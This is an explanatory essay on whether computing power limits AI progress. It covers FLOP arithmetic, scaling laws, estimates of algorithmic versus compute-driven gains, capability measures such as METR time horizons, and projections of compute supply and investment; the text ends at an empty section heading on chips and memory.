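# Is computing power the bottleneck for advanced AI, and how quickly would better AI change society?

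## What is computing power used for in AI, and what would make it a bottleneck?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to do arithmetic. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) uses very large amounts of it, both when companies develop a system and each time someone asks the system a question. Many forecasts of AI's effect on society are based on a sequence of steps that starts with compute. More compute, or better use of it, makes AI systems more capable, meaning that they can do more tasks and harder ones. Companies then deploy the systems, and businesses, governments and households fit them into what they already do. Deployment then changes society by affecting jobs, output, science or security.

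A shortage of chips might hold back AI capability, unless better algorithms make up for it. Even a capable system might change little for years if firms do not reorganise around it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, uses one equation for how compute and algorithms produce capability and another for how capability produces economic output. It also covers a case in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving AI software but hardly better at other paid work. Capability would then rise quickly by one measure, while the economy changed little.

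### What the chips do

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's text. The text is split into tokens, chunks that are often part of a word. To produce each new token, chips multiply and add numbers using all the parameters, or only some of them in certain designs. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter used, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

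Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token of existing text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. Training the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take one chip doing 400 trillion operations a second about 475 years, or 10,000 such chips about two and a half weeks.

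Companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs and tests that guide later models. For example, a laboratory has to train small models with and without a new design change to see whether it helps. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for the laboratory's own staff.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for training that did not directly shape any public product. They found no public data on how much inference compute laboratories use for their own research.

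All three uses draw on the same chips. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says companies constantly trade off developing better products against serving current users, and mentions reports that research and development took roughly 60% of the total. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude, Anthropic's model, were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Such rationing shows that compute is scarce but not that research has slowed, because a company can ration its customers to protect its experiments, or cut back experiments to serve its customers.

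### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 on one simple measure of capability, predicting text as accurately as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

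Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it can use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of performance with a quarter of the compute. Effective compute has then risen twelvefold, so matching the new model with the old methods would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the laboratory had bought no extra chips, effective compute would still have risen fourfold.

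The calculation assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of computing power in small runs and large ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made this assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because they had too little data to test it. If some methods help only in very large runs, part of the algorithmic gain depends on having the chips for those runs. The calculation also leaves out the experiments needed to find the fourfold saving.

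### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call compute the bottleneck sometimes mean only that more of it would speed progress. The evidence for this is good. Ho and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute raises measured capability by about the same amount.

Others mean that only more compute would speed up AI progress. A laboratory could hire twice as many researchers, or give them much better AI assistants, but they would all be waiting for the same chips. This is a bottleneck in the strict sense, an input so scarce that adding more of the others yields little. Still others mean that progress would stop if the supply of compute stopped growing. That is a much stronger claim, though people often confuse the two in conversation.

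Extra compute can speed up research even when compute isn't the bottleneck, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of experimental compute and 100 units of researchers' time. If each can partly replace the other, research output might be the square root of their product, which is 100. Doubling either one raises output to 141. Suppose a second laboratory has 100 units of compute and 200 of researchers' time, but every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so output equals whichever input is smaller. Doubling its compute doubles its output, while doubling its researchers' time leaves output unchanged. Extra compute helps in both laboratories, so knowing that it helped isn't enough to tell them apart. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate it for AI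 research was inconclusive.

Even a laboratory that gains nothing from extra researchers still makes progress when its compute stops growing, because it can run the same number of experiments every year and some of them will find improvements. Its rate of progress then depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation in which the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research effort, A is the efficiency reached so far, λ is the return to extra effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays fixed and β is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, for example from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. Efficiency keeps rising, but its annual growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. Progress would stop only if there were a further constraint, such as a ceiling on what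 algorithms can extract from a given stock of chips, or a need for ever larger experiments to find new ideas.

The historical record does not rule out such a dependence, because nobody has observed a leading laboratory working for years with a constant supply of compute. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would still have raised capability at about half the observed rate, with a wide margin of error. This suggests that progress would not stop entirely if compute stopped growing, but laboratories' stocks of chips were growing throughout, so the experiments behind those algorithms had more and more compute available.

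Newer evidence counts against the claim that only more compute would speed progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. However, AI assistants run on inference compute, and the finding about training runs does not show how much the compute used for experiments grew.

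### How researchers measure capability

These arguments depend on a measure of capability, and two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore model each score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.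 Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index does not include speed or price. It leans towards mathematics and reasoning, its questions often have little in common with paid work, and a single number cannot show that a model writes code well but reads images badly. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks.

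METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer tasks, rewriting a financial testing tool so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the length of each of those tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task. The researchers fitted a curve, σ(β(log h − log t)), for the chance that a model completes a task of length t, where β here is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve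 crosses one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and a model usually finishes them faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

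The original tasks all had automatic scoring, and none involved dealing with other people or programs. The human testers also had no prior familiarity with them. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a "two-hour task" may be 20 minutes' work for an insider. Horizons also vary between fields, and METR (2026) estimates that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that because the tasks were artificial and the group of testers was small and unrepresentative, the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

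That criticism is too harsh about the human timings. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the growth rate is more reliable than any one model's figure. Witkin's complaint about realism still stands, though METR has partly addressed it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment.

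Equal gains on these measures also may not reflect equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Epoch AI intends ten points on the ECI to mean the same anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. If Lewis is right, Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up, which METR measured on the company's own version of the ECI, describes the index and only loosely describes capability.

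### What counts as an effect on society

The end of the chain also needs defining. The lowest threshold is a useful product, meaning one that people choose to use and pay for. AI passed this threshold some time ago. Scientific American reports that four million developers use OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, each week.

A measurable change in jobs or output is harder to reach. It has to show in the figures for an occupation, an industry or a country, and stand out from everything else that affects them. If AI saved every programmer one hour in an eight-hour day, and programmers were one worker in a hundred, the programmers would notice at once. But the whole economy would save only about an eighth of one per cent of its working time, which a statistician could easily miss. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction by letting "output" in their equations mean either one AI company's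 revenue or a country's GDP. They observe that effects on company revenue are plainly under way already, and could pay for much more compute before GDP changed much.

Transformative AI, the highest threshold, would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would be transformative, and their trend pointed to such a system around mid-2029. But that date is for software tasks in a test suite. Anyone who reads it as a date for mass unemployment is assuming that the skill carries over to other work and that employers adopt such systems at once. Much disagreement about dates comes from confusing what AI can do with how much it has changed the economy. Two people who predict 2029 and 2045 may hold the same view of the technology if the first means the year an AI system can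 do a month's programming and the second means the year the economy no longer resembles today's.

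## How much of AI's progress has come from more computing power?

The case for compute was first based on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods able to use a lot of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, most researchers had tried to give their programs an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, programs that learn from examples replaced hand-designed rules for finding edges.

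Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which is nearly true over the length of one project. With fixed computing power, the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and after a few years a method that can use more of it overtakes one that relies on built-in knowledge. Progress still required new methods as well as more compute, because researchers had to invent forms of search and learning that could play Go.

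OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest well-known training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

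A chart of rising compute doesn't show whether compute drove progress or followed it. Some people argued in 2018 that it followed, because a laboratory pays for an enormous run only after a method has proved worth the money. They also saw signs that researchers weren't short of compute. In a Stanford contest to train an image classifier quickly, programmers cut the training time on one type of Google chip from twelve and a half hours to under three, largely with known techniques that few people had bothered to use. This is weak evidence, because some of the gain probably came from adapting old software to a new chip. OpenAI's own list of important results that needed little compute is better evidence. It includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. By OpenAI's figures, the original transformer used about a twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo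 Zero.

Experiments that use little compute can therefore produce very important ideas. Whether more compute alone makes a model better is a separate question, which researchers can answer by keeping the method fixed and changing only the scale.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over many tokens, so it is low when the model gives those tokens high probabilities. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute. Changing the model's shape, for example by making it deeper and narrower, had little effect on the loss.

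Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. In one formula for compute, loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 3.4%, since 2^(−0.050) is about 0.966. Halving the loss would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula:

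L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the experiments.

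Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of text. The data penalty dominates if the model is too large, and the size penalty dominates if it is too small. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier training set-up, which had made short runs look worse than necessary.

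They tested the new rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests and was cheaper to run. The laboratory got this improvement without extra chips, so it counts as algorithmic progress, although it came from research on how to allocate compute.

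The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies now often use far more, because a small model with extra training costs less to run for customers.

The formula also shows why each further gain takes more compute. If a laboratory always divides its compute in the best way, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where the exponent is about −0.154 with the fitted values. Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 above E. Ten times the compute brings that down to 0.28, a hundred times to 0.20 and a thousand times to 0.14. The three tenfold increases gain 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, although each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss above E takes about 90 times the compute.

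*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partly reconstructed the original data and disputed both the fitted constants and their margins of error. But the form of the equation implies diminishing returns whatever the exact constants are. Those returns are less discouraging than they look, because a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, rises steadily with each tenfold increase in compute.

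### Dividing the credit

Scaling laws describe how performance changes with compute when the method stays the same, but over the past decade laboratories changed both at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the same collections of text.

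They took the Hoffmann formula and replaced N (parameters) and D (training tokens) with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A parameter or a token in a 2023 model then counts for more than one in a 2013 model. They chose the growth rates that best fit the observed losses. If a later model does better than its size and data would predict, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

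The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency grew roughly threefold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which credit each factor with the average amount it adds across every possible order of adding the factors. By that method, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

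These figures are uncertain. Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000 times, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison. The method also assumes that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best researchers, the method can misattribute gains from better algorithms to compute, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

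*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers more of the development process. The 2024 estimate was only for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Whitfill and colleagues instead used METR's time horizon, which reflects both stages. They first compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. Ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

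Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Compute alone would have had to grow almost 14-fold a year to produce that. It grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better algorithms. The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 2 to 37, and the estimate assumes that the two families of models it relies on are typical.

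Some estimates are higher. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and one set of results has a median of 16-fold a year. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't produce a model better than the teacher.

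Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so comparing them is the natural way to divide the credit. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and compute's share of the growth is ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or 1.50 / 2.60, which is 58%. If algorithms improve tenfold instead, effective compute grows 45-fold and compute's share is 1.50 / 3.81, or 40%.

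| Estimate | What it measures | Algorithmic gain per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after pretraining | 3× | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 55% |
| Ho's 2026 guess, Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 40% |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16× | 35% |

Under Ho's range of 2 to 50, compute's share would be anywhere from 68% down to 28%. The data therefore don't show whether compute has contributed more than algorithms, but they make it hard to argue that either contributed little.

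These shares also credit algorithms with discoveries that themselves required compute. Whitfill and colleagues use the standard model of innovation, R^λ × A^(1−β), with experimental compute as the only research input. Over time, algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do algorithms, so compute deserves nearly all the credit in this version of the model, which leaves out researchers. When they added human staff, with about two-thirds of the weight in research, halving the growth of compute still slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%. One reason is that OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. The calculation leaves out AI assistants, which could change the result.

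### Methods that pay off only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small training runs and large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

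They then compared it with an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Together, the changes between the two designs reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from each change separately had given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data and other untested changes included, the total came to less than 100, far below 22,000.

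Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The factor of 7.9 was for an easy target. When they set a harder one, which takes more compute to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. The transformer's loss falls more steeply than the LSTM's as compute increases, so the gap between them widens. In contrast, a transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any scale.

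A small difference in slope can produce a large difference in the compute needed over a long range. Suppose the loss of an old design falls with compute C as C^(−0.08) and that of a new design as C^(−0.10). To match the new design at C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. Its disadvantage therefore grows as C^0.25, which is a tenfold increase for each 10,000-fold increase in compute.

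Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain, and both matter more in larger runs.

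Credit for progress is hard to divide between ideas and compute when an idea's benefit grows with scale. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, yet its measured advantage over the older LSTM kept rising for years because laboratories trained larger models. An analyst who saw only the rising efficiency would think that researchers kept finding new ideas. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all share one further improvement. The series' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, most of the transformer's benefit would never have appeared, so the credit belongs jointly to the idea and the compute. If improvements depend on scale in this way, a given improvement would also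 be worth more to a laboratory with a larger budget.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on the curves holding over a range more than 100,000 times larger. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

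Algorithmic progress might not stall without more compute, because researchers would look for different methods. They knew that larger runs were coming, so they looked for methods that would work well in them. Had they expected a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for methods that save compute at small scale, and they might have found more of them. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that supports this: the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level, a fixed target that is tiny by today's standards, has risen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. But Sutton's history is largely about researchers who did plan for fixed computing power, and their methods tended to level off. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, also asks why nobody has found these small-scale methods already if they are easy to find. The argument is enough to reject the idea that algorithmic progress depends wholly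 on growing compute, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the past pace to continue without it.

### Better data

A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to believe because it would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, a model released almost six years earlier. Ho points out that the two designs aren't different enough to make that plausible.

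Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the improvement that compute can't explain came from better training text. Researchers usually call all of this improvement "algorithmic", including the part due to better data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models), much of it mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmarks. Laboratories also pay experts to write examples, and two companies that organise this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

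Millidge based this judgment on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar test. They combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15 over the period, or 1.57 a year, well below the factor of 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

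Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used a different method and found a similar figure, with algorithms improving about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size were held fixed. At that rate, compute would account for about three-quarters of the growth in effective compute. But both results leave out improvements that help only at large scale. Patel and Han add that small models benefit especially from carefully selected text because they have little capacity, whereas large ones can learn from almost anything useful. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. For example, a change that stops a run on 100,000 chips from failing saves no compute in a test on a few chips.

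If Millidge is right, good data could become a bottleneck. Selecting the best pages from the web works only while there are better pages left to select, and Patel and Han's newer collections are mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues can support either side. In their fit, most of the algorithmic gain came from needing less data, but the fit doesn't show whether models learned more from each token or the tokens were better. A shortage of text matters less if models learn more from each token, but if the gain came from better tokens, laboratories have to keep finding or making good ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several ways data could run short and concludes that they would slow a rapid acceleration in AI but not prevent it.

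Gains attributed to better data or algorithms can also come from computing power. When a large model writes the text used to train a smaller one, researchers usually count only the smaller model's training compute. The smaller model then looks remarkably efficient because the count leaves out the larger model's compute.

### The speed-up with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which laboratories began to release in 2024, made it even harder to tell how much of AI's progress has come from computing power. These models write out long step-by-step working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

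Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, including a straight line and several curves that bend upwards, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. One straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models described these three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

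The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

This speed-up reflects more computing power as well as better algorithms. Reasoning models use more inference compute for each answer, and laboratories expanded reinforcement learning at about the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, but at a substantially higher cost per answer. Counting only training compute includes the benefit but omits that extra cost. The three measures that sped up also mainly test programming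 and mathematics, where software can check answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

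## How long can the supply of computing power keep growing?

In January 2022 CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that the growth of training compute would soon slow down, if it hadn't already. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, a little over fivefold growth a year. CSET expected this growth to slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large training runs caused congestion between processors that was hard to manage. It expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without a record amount of compute.

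Growth has slowed only a little since then. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on training compute, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The largest training systems of 2024 had about 100,000 faster chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 still faster ones in 2026. The computing power of a leading training system would then have grown about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year.

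CSET was right about the obstacles but underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the whole year.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

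The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). While its power capacity tripled each year, its computing power grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose, reaching 10–15% by the end of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%.

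Companies' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's stock for long. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with a combined 20% share grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold, they will have about 80% of it within five years. The world's supply may already be growing more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years, around the middle of 2029.

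From then on, the laboratories' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require annual investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of today's US GDP. Only an economy that AI had already sped up greatly could afford that. Even a constant budget would keep computing power growing, though, because it adds new chips to the stock every year.

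### Waiting for data centres and for returns

Growth could also slow before the laboratories run out of chips to take over. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer to build and that investors want to see returns from one project before paying for a much larger one. It estimated the time from planning a project to using it at different levels of spending:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time |
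|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time a project takes to build. Suppose investors will pay for ten times as much compute only after the last project has run for a year. If projects take one year to build, compute can grow tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. If they take four years, it can grow tenfold every five years, or about 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have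 reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The argument applies to a laboratory's total compute, so a laboratory can still increase the compute for its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the total. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledged that the extra delay for each tenfold increase might be as little as four months.

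The leading laboratories' spending has shown no slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the essay.

Some of this spending was on computing power that already existed. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which has as much computing power as about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for a sum that could reach $15 billion a year with part of a second site. Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more computing power without adding to the world's supply. Higher prices also account for some of the growth in spending. The cost of renting an H100 rose by about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring,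 according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.

Worldwide figures fit the argument a little better. Growth in new computing power fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, but the rush that followed ChatGPT made 2023 unusual, and any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion, although demand had not weakened, because construction delays made other companies late in delivering capacity to it.

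The idea that investors would wait for returns has held up less well. They could watch sales of existing models instead of waiting for the next data centre to open. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

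### Chips and memory

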